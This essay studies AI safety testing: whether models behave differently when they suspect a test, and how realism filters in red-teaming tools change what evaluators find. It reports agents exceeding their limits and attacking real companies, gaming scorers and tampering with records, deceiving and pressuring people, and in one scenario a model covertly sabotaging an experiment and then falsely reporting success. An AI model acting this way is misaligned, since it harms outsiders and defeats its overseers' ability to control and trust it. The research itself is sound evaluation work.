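To find out whether suspicion changes behaviour, researchers have to add or remove it. Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in 2025, as Hobbhahn (2025) describes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The model committed more covert misconduct when they removed remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and less when they inserted similar remarks into reasoning that had none. The effect was clear but partial. Hobbhahn suggests that removing the visible remarks may leave some hidden recognition of the test in place.

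Whether a model suspects it is being tested matters more as such suspicion becomes more common. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of safety tests in which o3 voiced suspicion rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stage of its training, before any safety training. Such remarks are rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in roughly 0.01% of a sample of its staff's coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures come from different models, so the comparison is rough. But if a model behaves well in tests because it suspects they are tests, it could behave considerably worse in real use.

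Developers have also tried to weaken a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features associated with things like fake or suspicious content. Hobbhahn reports that suppressing some of these features made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. This kind of intervention raised the model's blackmail rate from zero to about 7%. Li and colleagues cite the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 as further evidence that such interventions change safety-relevant behaviour.

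*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues that gives some reason to trust the method of adjusting a model's activations during a test. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, so they knew how it would behave with real users. Adjusting its activations made it behave during a test as it would with real users.

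When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's recognition of the test, it resorted to blackmail in about 7% of runs and refrained in the other 93%. This suggests that its perfect score depended partly, but not entirely, on recognizing the test. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the intervention may have left some recognition intact or disturbed something else in the model.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about testing barely changed the answers of open reasoning models. The results for Claude and o3 may therefore not apply to every model.

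### Evidence that it can make behaviour worse

Models can be more likely to comply with a harmful request when nothing real appears to be at stake. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) wrote 150 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether they named something real. For example, one request was for a forged transcript from Stanford University, and the other was for one from "Test University". QwQ-32B, an open model, complied with 69.7% of the fictional requests and 36.2% of the real ones. Two other models also complied more often when the name was fictional.

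Part of this difference may be reasonable, since a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist is of little use to a fraudster. But Abdelnabi and Salem also changed the models' parameters to make them reason more or less about being tested. The table shows how often each model then complied with the requests that named real institutions.

| Model | Unaltered | Suspicion weakened | Suspicion strengthened |
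|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Strengthening suspicion made all three models more compliant, though Qwen3 only slightly. Weakening it made the other two safer but doubled Qwen3's compliance. Suspicion therefore seems to have made Qwen3 less compliant and the others more compliant. But Qwen3's compliance rose whether suspicion was strengthened or weakened, so the alterations may have changed more than suspicion.

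The kind of test a model thinks it is taking may explain some of these differences. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. OpenAI's researchers similarly say that a model may correctly infer that it is in a safety test but wrongly conclude that it must obey to pass.

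Telling a model that it is being graded can also have a different effect from telling it that the situation is hypothetical. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with an added sentence about the context. On average, telling the models that a grader would assess the answer reduced compliance by 4.8 percentage points, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it by 5.8 points. Calling the situation hypothetical barely changed the average, but raised compliance by 30 points in one model, Qwen2-7B. If a model is careful both when the stakes are real and when it is being graded, then a test is unrealistic when it looks inconsequential, whether or not the model recognizes it as a test.

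Safety that depends on a model's ability to tell what is real can also fail in real use. Gemini 3 mistook true news from 2025 for a fabrication, and a deployed model that makes the same mistake about a harmful request might comply because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

### Twenty runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro

Finding out which effect is stronger would take more runs than one recent comparison included. In one simulation in their summer 2026 report, Lynch and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an opportunity to secretly sabotage an experiment. The model said it suspected a test in 12 of 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%).

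There are too few runs to tell whether suspicion encouraged sabotage. One more case of sabotage among the eight runs without voiced suspicion would have raised their rate from 50% to 63%, above the 58% for runs with it. The 95% confidence intervals are about 32–81% for the runs with voiced suspicion and 22–78% for the rest, so the data are compatible with suspicion doubling the rate of sabotage or halving it. If the true rates were 58% and 50%, researchers would need more than 500 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

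More runs would not solve every problem, because Gemini may have suspected a test in some of the eight runs without mentioning it. Lynch and colleagues call the split weak evidence either way.

### Test prompts and production prompts

Nostalgebraist, who reworked the blackmail scenario, argues that much of the problem comes from how researchers write their prompts. Researchers often begin a test by telling the model what it is and what its task will be, in a style few real products use. Some also tell the model that it has a private scratchpad its developers can't read, which a real developer would have no reason to say. In an older test of whether models could manipulate people, the prompt included the scoring method.

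Nostalgebraist had taken more care over realism in a role-playing exercise done for fun. To get Claude Opus 4 to play a misaligned AI, Nostalgebraist adapted the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat service, reasoning that the model associates that style with real users. Nostalgebraist wants testers to make their scenarios similarly realistic, with working scaffolds, computers full of irrelevant files, and colleagues who write like people. Testers should also check whether the model treats the situation as real before drawing conclusions from its behavior, and counting the remarks it spontaneously makes about whether the situation is real would not be enough.

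Someone who helped write Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 replied that its tests were much less obvious than the manipulation test. The team had also run some informal, unpublished checks. But this person agreed that realism was one of the biggest concerns about most public tests.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open models in scenarios like the blackmail test and found that their awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that told the models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. If this holds more widely, testers should worry less about details such as convincing company names and more about whether anyone would give an agent that task.

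### Distrusting good results as well

Nostalgebraist aimed this criticism mainly at reassuring results. A deceptive model that recognized Anthropic's tests could have produced much the same system card as a safe one. In public, people more often use the criticism to dismiss failures.

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of test runs and almost never in real use. If it misbehaves 2% of the time when suspicious and 20% of the time otherwise, the measured rate in testing will be 5.6%, while the rate in use will be about 20%. If it instead misbehaves 20% of the time when suspicious and 2% of the time otherwise, the measured rate will be 16.4%, while the rate in use will be about 2%. So we can't tell whether a test result is too high or too low just from knowing that the model often recognizes the test.

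Claude Opus 4 may have recognized the office scenario, in which it had a 96% blackmail rate, as a test. A critic who discounts that result for this reason should also discount the zeros that later Claude models scored on the same test, unless there is evidence that suspicion makes Claude behave worse. The limited evidence on Claude mostly suggests that suspicion makes it behave better, so its failures may be understated. The objection is a better reason to discount QwQ's failures.

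David Sacks's objection concerns frequency, so it is unaffected. But the argument that the model was only acting applies to good behaviour as much as to bad. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that applied it to both. One of Anthropic's models voiced suspicion that it was being tested so often that the evaluator considered its tests unreliable and declined to judge whether the model was aligned or misaligned.

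## Whether the failures have appeared outside tests

In the April 2026 interview that Fox Business recounts, David Sacks said that about a year had passed since the blackmail study and nobody had seen the behaviour in the wild. Anyone can check this claim, but the answer depends on how closely an incident has to resemble the test. Four incidents from 2026 are relevant. None involved blackmail or an agent trying to avoid replacement, but in each, an agent acted against real people or organisations in a way that nobody appears to have intended.

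### An agent whose code was rejected

The first incident happened two months before Sacks spoke. Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. By his account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), the project was receiving so much poor code from AI agents that it had begun to require a human who understood each change.

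In February, an account under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) judged that the account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the proposal as a matter of routine. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice.

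This case resembles the office blackmail scenario in that a person blocked an agent's goal and the agent went after his reputation. Some models in the blackmail study also exposed the executive's affair instead of threatening to. But the agent that went after Shambaugh had no secret to exploit, and the worst thing that had happened to it was a rejected suggestion, a much weaker provocation than any in the blackmail study. It was also in real use, so the case counts against the view that only an elaborate trap can produce such conduct.

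It is less clear how much of this the agent did on its own. Mossdorf, in *WTF*, says only that the bot "apparently" published the post. Whoever ran the agent chose its instructions, and could have told it to be combative or to write about its rejections. If so, the post would be weak evidence about the model's propensity. It would still show that people give deployed agents instructions that lead to such acts, which critics of contrived prompts tend to doubt.

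### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other, but they got around both restrictions. By 13 July they had administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and had downloaded four private code repositories.

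OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

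The trouble began with tasks that nobody could complete. In some of them, the specified flaw doesn't actually allow anyone to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. We can use these figures to compare how likely an unsolved task and a solved one were to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

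An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason more, so difficulty and persistence may both have contributed.

Agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They did not submit them because they believed a scoring program would read the record of their actions and reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have had a perfect score at any time. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

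Early reports described a simpler motive. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also says they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR places more emphasis on the agents' interest in the scorer. It had an AI system label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one label per agent. The system labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, but its investigators also quote many agents reasoning about the scorer.

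Neither motive is self-preservation. Some agents risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One agent with a large budget left objected that volunteering would forfeit its chance of success, but agreed after others urged it to. Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed and had little to lose, but an agent whose main concern was to keep running would have had no reason to volunteer.

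Palisade Research's experiment, in which models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their maths problems, is therefore a closer precedent for what the Hugging Face agents did than the blackmail study is. The agents behaved similarly, but on a far larger scale.

In both the office scenario and ExploitGym, the agent had no legitimate way to succeed, though it could have accepted failure. Researchers had closed off the alternatives on purpose in the office scenario, while in ExploitGym this happened by accident.

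Many of the agents also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the user had authorized attacks only on the test server. Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. Agents occasionally acted on ethical objections. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

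These agents correctly identified their situation as a test and still did real damage, because their focus on the scorer led them to a real company.

### Real companies in a simulated exercise

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of these tests. The earliest incidents dated from April. Each model's task was to find a flag on another machine, and its prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that supplied the test environments.

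The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it eventually recognized that the system was real but kept going, and in two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

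Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it had noted that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that the internet it could access was fake, partly because the date was 2026. Gemini 3 had made the same kind of mistake about the year 2025, but only in a conversation.

The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the company had no connection to the exercise.

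These acts differ from blackmail in that the testers had asked the models to break into something. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it concedes the distinction isn't sharp. That description fits the research model best and Opus 4.7 worst, since Opus 4.7 had identified the systems it was in as a real company's and stayed in them.

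Mythos 5's attack shows that an agent can do real harm while treating its situation as fiction. The model never reconsidered its conclusion that the internet was fake, and it mistook the automated scanners that installed its package for scripted parts of the exercise.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate could be higher among runs where Claude had the chance to attack outsiders, because many of the runs may have had no working route to the internet. The figure also doesn't apply to customers' use, where Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks.

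### The British runs on the live internet

In the remaining case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had connected the agents to the internet on purpose. AISI also disables some safety filters in its tests, and its *Incident Report* calls these conditions "deliberately permissive". Between 25 and 28 July, it made 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

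In the most serious sequence, described in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, an agent tried to get malicious code into somebody else's project and pressured human reviewers and their AI coding tools to run it. When its actions were questioned, it reportedly altered earlier records and considered continuing under another identity. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent behaving in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

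Of the three incidents that began in tests, this one most resembles the contrived scenarios. The agent tried to deceive and pressure a person without being told to. As in the Hugging Face incident, its apparent motive was to complete the assigned challenge. Nothing in the scenario threatened the agent or conflicted with a goal of its own.

The setting is harder to classify. The internet connection was working as AISI intended, so this wasn't a misconfiguration like Anthropic's, but it wasn't deployment either. In a passage quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI says its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Out-Law adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. But OpenAI said that the two actions by its model broke the prompt's rules on internet use. Both accounts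 could be true if the prompt restricted how agents used the internet but didn't mention conduct towards other people.

One of the seven models committed nearly all the violations, so the average of 8% of runs doesn't describe any of them. It is also unclear how many different situations the runs covered, because the blog post that Cyber Daily quotes mentions one challenge and the technical report that Willison quotes mentions two. In either case, the result is much stronger evidence about those challenges than about agents on the internet in general.

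### What it means that nobody had seen it

Judging by these four incidents, Sacks's claim still holds for blackmail. If he meant that agents act against people only in scenarios researchers invented, the matplotlib case had already made that doubtful when he spoke, and the events of July made it untenable.

A lack of observed failures is also weak evidence when few people are looking for them. Some of Anthropic's incidents happened in the same month as Sacks's interview, but Anthropic found them only when it searched its records in July. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not appreciate the messages' significance. The company first detected suspicious activity linked to the Hugging Face intrusion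 on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended.

Blackmail would be harder to detect than any of these, because the victim may stay silent to protect a secret. If one case in 50 became public and agents blackmailed 100 people in a year, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 20 victims, it would be about 67%. A year with no public cases would therefore be fairly good evidence against 100 cases, but hardly any evidence against 20.

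Incident reports prove that AI failures, and the inputs that trigger them, occur outside tests, but they don't show how often. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Nobody can calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many tasks agents performed in the same period.

### Faulty tests or confirmed warnings

One could read the incidents as faults of test design. Three of the four happened during security tests in which safeguards were reduced and agents were told to break into systems. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages from other agents that distracted them from their work. It also built a test of how readily models compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, giving a model the system prompt and scaffold of OpenAI's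 coding product could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold.

The reduction is encouraging, but it may not apply to the model that led the attack. METR reports that OpenAI deactivated that model after the incident and that OpenAI's researchers could no longer use it, so the experiments probably involved other models. A hundredfold reduction can still leave a meaningful risk. If an agent compromised outside systems in 5% of certain tasks, the reduced rate would be 1 in 2,000, and a large company might give its agents thousands of such tasks.

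Test design explains fairly well when the agents misbehaved, since the misbehavior was concentrated on unsolved tasks, but it explains much less about why they responded as they did. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to fail, but attacking another company goes further, and many of the agents did it knowing that it was outside their instructions. Test design also doesn't account for the differences between models. Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing a real target, while Anthropic's research model stopped. Their scenarios were not identical, and Anthropic warns against treating the incidents as a controlled comparison, but a faulty connection can't be the whole cause if two models respond to it in opposite ways. No fault in a test explains the attack on Shambaugh either.

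Agents also face impossible tasks outside security tests. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training an ordinary spreadsheet to complete. The agent couldn't open the online files it needed, so it tried to break into an internal system to reach them. Another agent was told to publish a post showing a particular time. The interface had no way to set this, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour, which became more common during one training run. Deployed agents will run into the same obstacles, because links break and permissions are missing in offices every day.

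People who had taken the contrived tests seriously can read the incidents as confirmation. They had warned that agents might knowingly harm outsiders and deceive people without anyone asking them to, and agents have now done so. The incidents also show that models do such things when the other people involved are real, not only when they are fictional.

This reading is weakest on motives. The blackmail study drew attention to agents that faced replacement or disagreed with their operators, and neither condition appears in any of the four incidents. The Hugging Face agents also did little to hide from people. At least 20% of those METR examined showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, but in the cases it saw, the aim was to fool an automated scorer. The agents discussed these plans openly in their written reasoning, and METR found only weak and rare signs that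 any of them aimed to avoid detection by humans. METR relied on AI systems to search most of the records, so it could have missed some signs. Even so, its findings look more like cheating in an exam than a concealed plan against the people in charge.

The contrived tests also gave little warning of how agents would behave in large groups. The blackmail study tested one model alone in an office. At Hugging Face, agents shared stolen credentials, assigned each other work and treated the message board as an authority. OpenAI thinks this behavior developed partly because it had rewarded models in training for working together through an approved tool. Even a realistic test would not have revealed the behavior if it involved only one agent.

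The incidents therefore support the contrived tests' findings about what kinds of acts agents are capable of, but count against using the blackmail scenario to explain why agents commit them. In July, someone who had prepared only for agents that resist replacement would have been watching for the wrong cause.

### Compiler bugs that only a machine would find

Four incidents are too few to show how often failures found with strange inputs also matter in ordinary use. Software engineers have measured this for a different kind of program, the compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. To find bugs in compilers, they use fuzzers, programs that automatically generate many test inputs. Much of the code a fuzzer generates is so odd that no programmer would write it, so a bug it finds might never affect anyone.

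*A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) examined whether a sample of bugs that fuzzers had found in Clang/LLVM, a widely used compiler, changed the compiled versions of real applications. Almost half of them did, but they altered very few functions and caused few failures in the applications' own tests. The researchers checked some of the changes by hand and found that they either made no difference to what the program did or would matter only in very specific circumstances.

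The researchers also looked at bugs from other sources, including ones users had reported because their own code was affected. The bugs found by fuzzers had at least as much impact as these. This would surprise anyone who ranks bugs by how natural the triggering input looks, since the users' bugs had all arisen in real work.

The distinction between an input and the fault it exposes also applies to language models. A fuzzer's program may be unique, but ordinary code can also trigger the compiler bug it reveals. Similarly, ordinary text might also divert a model's attention from a harmful request, as a gibberish suffix can. Researchers could check for this in usage records, much as the compiler researchers looked for each bug's effects in real applications.

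The numbers for compilers don't apply to language models. Engineers can usually correct a compiler bug on its own and compare the compiler's output with and without the bug, but nobody can remove a single failure from a language model so cleanly. A wrong translation is also easier to recognize than it is to decide whether an agent has acted improperly. And an application's own tests don't include an attacker, who might deliberately create the specific circumstances in which a harmless-looking bug becomes useful.

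## How a realism requirement changes what evaluators search for

Many evaluators search for misconduct only on realistic inputs, because someone has to read each suspicious transcript and decide whether the model did anything wrong. This saves a lot of reading but limits which failures they can find.

### Severity, realism and the search loop

An automated search needs a number to increase. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), a study of automated red-teaming, starts from the average harm score that a classifier gives to a model's answers:

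severity(x) = average of T(x, z) over the answers z that the model gives to input x

where T runs from 0 for a harmless answer to 1 for the most toxic. A realism requirement adds a condition:

maximize severity(x), subject to realism(x) ≥ r

Here realism(x) is a score from a person or another model, and r is the lowest score the evaluators accept. They could instead add the severity and realism scores, so that a severe enough failure makes up for an unrealistic input. Suppose one input scores 0.9 for severity and 0.5 for realism, and another scores 0.2 and 0.7. With r set at 0.6, the cutoff discards the first input and keeps the second, but adding the scores ranks the first higher, at 1.4 to 0.9.

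Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model tests another, runs such a search roughly as follows.

1. Propose a scenario. A researcher starts from a hypothesis, such as that a model will endorse a bad idea if the user claims to be an expert. Anthropic calls the written description of the scenario a seed instruction.
2. Run it. An auditor model plans the test, simulates the surroundings and talks to the target model.
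3. Judge it. Another model scores the transcript on several kinds of misconduct, and people read the ones that Anthropic calls "most concerning".
4. Revise the seed instruction and run the test again.

Evaluators can apply a realism requirement when they choose the scenario, while the auditor is writing, or when they decide which transcripts to keep.

### Searching for severity alone

A search that only has to find successful attacks tends to find one and repeat it. *Stable-GFlowNet* describes attacker models that produce the same high-scoring prompt almost every time. It instead trains the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its severity score, so a prompt with half the score of another still appears half as often.

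Searches also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In *WeirdChat* (2026), Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues searched for prompts that led models to encourage self-harm, and found that their first judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports more of this exploitation, and simpler attacks, when the reward came directly from an automatic detector. Detailed instructions and a variety of judging models seem to have prevented most of the exploitation.

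An attacker model can also succeed in a test by changing things that no real attacker controls. *GPT-Red* (2026) sets out to train an agent that gets other agents to do things such as leak private data. It requires attacks to be valid, meaning that they change only the parts of the test that a realistic adversary could reach. A valid attack can still look as strange as a gibberish suffix.

False positives and repeated failures waste reviewers' time. Suppose a search produces 10,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain real misconduct, and the judge catches all 50 but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then have about 250 transcripts to read, and only a fifth of them are real failures. That proportion could be much lower in practice, because a search that rewards high scores will also favor transcripts that the judge wrongly flags. If many of the real failures are versions of the same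 trick, reviewers will learn little from reading all of them.

### Investigator agents that write ordinary prompts

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has found model failures by searching with ordinary language. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write readable prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in another model. *3b1b Talent*, a 3Blue1Brown recruiting page that summarizes the lab's work, reports that Transluce has also trained agents to write realistic prompts for open models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and that these agents discovered previously unknown failures, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages.

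Rare behaviour is hard to search for because the search gets almost no feedback. If a prompt produces the behaviour once in 100 million answers, an agent could try thousands of small changes to the prompt without learning which ones helped. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes how Transluce solves this by using a second model, the proposal model, to calculate a lower limit on how strongly a prompt elicits the behaviour.

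In the simplest case, the proposal model writes one answer that shows the behaviour, and the researchers compute how likely the tested model is to give that answer. If the probability is one in a billion, the total probability of the behaviour is at least that high, since other answers could show it too. A prompt change that raises the figure to four in a billion is an improvement the agent can learn from, even though nobody has yet seen the tested model misbehave.

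Even with only natural prompts, Chowdhury and colleagues had catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models by July 2026, all in response to a single user message. One model answered a question about cleaning grout with a sexual proposition. Another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. When the researchers sampled many more answers to the same prompts, some behaviours appeared in about 1% of the answers and others in nearly all of them.

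These results are strong evidence that models can fail on messages without gibberish or elaborate plots, but they don't show how often people send such messages. Schwettmann says the lab's search methods find situations that could elicit a behaviour, but don't show how likely those situations are in real use. She suggests measuring that with real user data or simulated users. The catalogue covers only single messages, so it also leaves out agents with tools.

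Searching for kinds of questions that cause failures, instead of individual questions, finds failures more relevant to deployment. Anthropic describes a method called abstractive red-teaming, which looks for categories of queries in which many of a model's answers break a principle it is supposed to follow. Hand-written tests contain too few queries to catch rare failures, while an optimized prompt is so specific that users are unlikely to send it. A failure across a category is harder to dismiss because users can encounter it without using a particular wording.

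### Petri's realism filters

In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a realism classifier checks each message from the auditor before the target model sees it. If the message looks too implausible, the classifier sends it back to be rewritten. The classifier should catch avoidable giveaways, such as inconsistent tool results or an obviously planted temptation, but leave in unusual authority, sensitive information and conflicting goals when the scenario depends on them. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary isn't always clear and that the classifier sometimes makes mistakes.

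Researchers also rewrote the seed instructions. They added specific names and places, removed wording that implied nobody was watching, made the opportunities for misconduct subtler, and moved them later. On Claude models, the two changes together led to a median 47.3% drop in signs that the target had recognized the test.

For most of the ten models tested, the rate of misconduct stayed about the same, which suggests that the less realistic tests had not been badly misleading. However, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had missed or ignored the subtler opportunities, which probably explains the drop.

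A drop like this can look like better behaviour. Suppose that in 100 runs of the original test, a model notices the opportunity 80 times and takes it 20 times. In 100 runs of the revised test, it notices the opportunity 40 times and takes it 10 times. The measured rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the model still takes a quarter of the opportunities it notices. To tell this apart from better behaviour, evaluators have to record what the model noticed as well as what it did. Zhang and colleagues do so in AM-BENCH, where the judge separately checks whether the agent showed awareness of the threat and of the opportunity.

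The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a version of the tool, lists the filter as off by default, with a minimum score of 0.6 when a user switches it on. When a message is rewritten, the original never reaches the target, so nobody learns whether it would have caused a failure.

Language models now check whole test environments too. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent that can't yet act on a harmful goal will save it in its memory for a later agent to carry out. They used language models to check every environment for realism and for signs of a test. Another model inspected each run's private reasoning, and the researchers discarded runs in which the agent suspected a test. But the researchers wrote the system prompt that supplied the harmful goal, and they say the most explicit version was not meant to be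 very realistic. An evaluation can therefore have openly artificial parts even if its environments pass a strict realism check.

Tests can become more realistic without producing fewer failures. In tests of whether models cheat on their tasks, an Anthropic project gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The share of comparisons in which the test looked more realistic than real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of cheating did not change significantly.

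The requirement is harder to satisfy when the harm itself looks unrealistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to improve tests for flattery with more natural user messages. The individual messages became more realistic, but the complete transcripts were no harder to tell from real use. The researchers found evidence that the obstacles were the harmful scenarios and the unnatural structure of the conversations. If a judge gives scenarios lower realism scores because they could lead to harm, a strict realism cutoff removes the scenarios evaluators most need.

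### Configurations that no one uses yet

If test inputs must resemble past traffic, evaluators will mostly search situations similar to those that have already occurred. Zhang and colleagues chose the industries in AM-BENCH partly from data on where AI is already in use. They also did not test every combination of threat, industry and opportunity, because some opportunities were not credible responses to some threats. Five threats, seven industries and seven opportunities allow 245 combinations, and the benchmark contains 35 scenarios. This is a sensible way to study office agents in 2026, but it could miss a strange combination that becomes common a year later.

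A language model that judges realism may be conservative in a similar way, since it learned what is normal from text written before its training ended. Programmers already leave coding agents running overnight in loops, which might not appear in an older judge's training data. In a more extreme case, a test scenario describing the intrusion into Hugging Face would probably have scored badly for realism a month before the intrusion happened.

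Anthropic tries to avoid this problem in its advice on writing seed instructions. It tells researchers that early ideas don't have to be immediately plausible and encourages them to consider situations that may only matter for more capable models. The filter's stated aim is also to make tests resemble current or future use. How well that works depends on whether the classifier can recognize plausible future use, which nobody can check against usage records.

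### What a filter can hide

A realism filter could discard more failures that matter than it keeps. Suppose an unrestricted search finds 200 failures, and the filter keeps 10 and rejects 190. If a tenth of the rejected failures have a realistic variant that also makes the model fail, the filter has discarded 19 failures that matter, nearly twice as many as it kept. Even if the proportion were only 6%, it would have discarded about 11.

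Reviewers could check a random sample of the rejected failures instead of all 190. If looking for a realistic variant takes two hours per failure, checking all of them takes 380 hours, while checking 30 takes 60. If a tenth of the rejected failures have a realistic variant, the full check takes 20 hours for each one found. Reviewers who checked only 30 would expect to find about three, with only about a 3% chance of finding none. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that less than a tenth of the rejected failures have a realistic variant.

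### The summer 2026 report as a search

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes a manual search. Lynch and colleagues imagined situations where an agent's failure would matter, wrote them up as simulated deployments, ran them in Petri and read the transcripts. They chose the clearest examples as case studies, and for the main ones they used only transcripts in which the model did not say it suspected a test. To estimate how often a behaviour occurred, they ran a fixed version of the scenario 20 times on each model and used GPT-5.5 to classify the results.

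In one simulated scenario, an agent had already objected to an AI company's experiment, and the project's leader had restricted where it could post. The team planned to remove certain internal patterns connected with introspection from a model. In the main transcript, the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, noticed that the training program would load a saved file without checking whether it was the approved one. It saved a file full of zeros, so the experiment ran normally but removed nothing. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked directly about changes.

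Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times covertly and eight times openly. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once, by making an unauthorized backup. The other ten models showed no covert sabotage in their 200 combined runs, although many interfered openly, including Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 11.

Lynch and colleagues warn against concluding that one model is dangerous and ten are safe, because they developed the scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low rate for another model may mean only that they did not find the version of the scenario that would make it fail. Suppose two models each commit sabotage on only one of 50 versions, in half of their runs, and the version is different for each model. If researchers revise the scenario until the first model fails, then test the second on that version, they will measure rates of 50% and zero for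 two equally unreliable models.

The small number of runs adds to the uncertainty. Zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, even for the exact scenario tested. Gemini's 11 covert interventions are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%.

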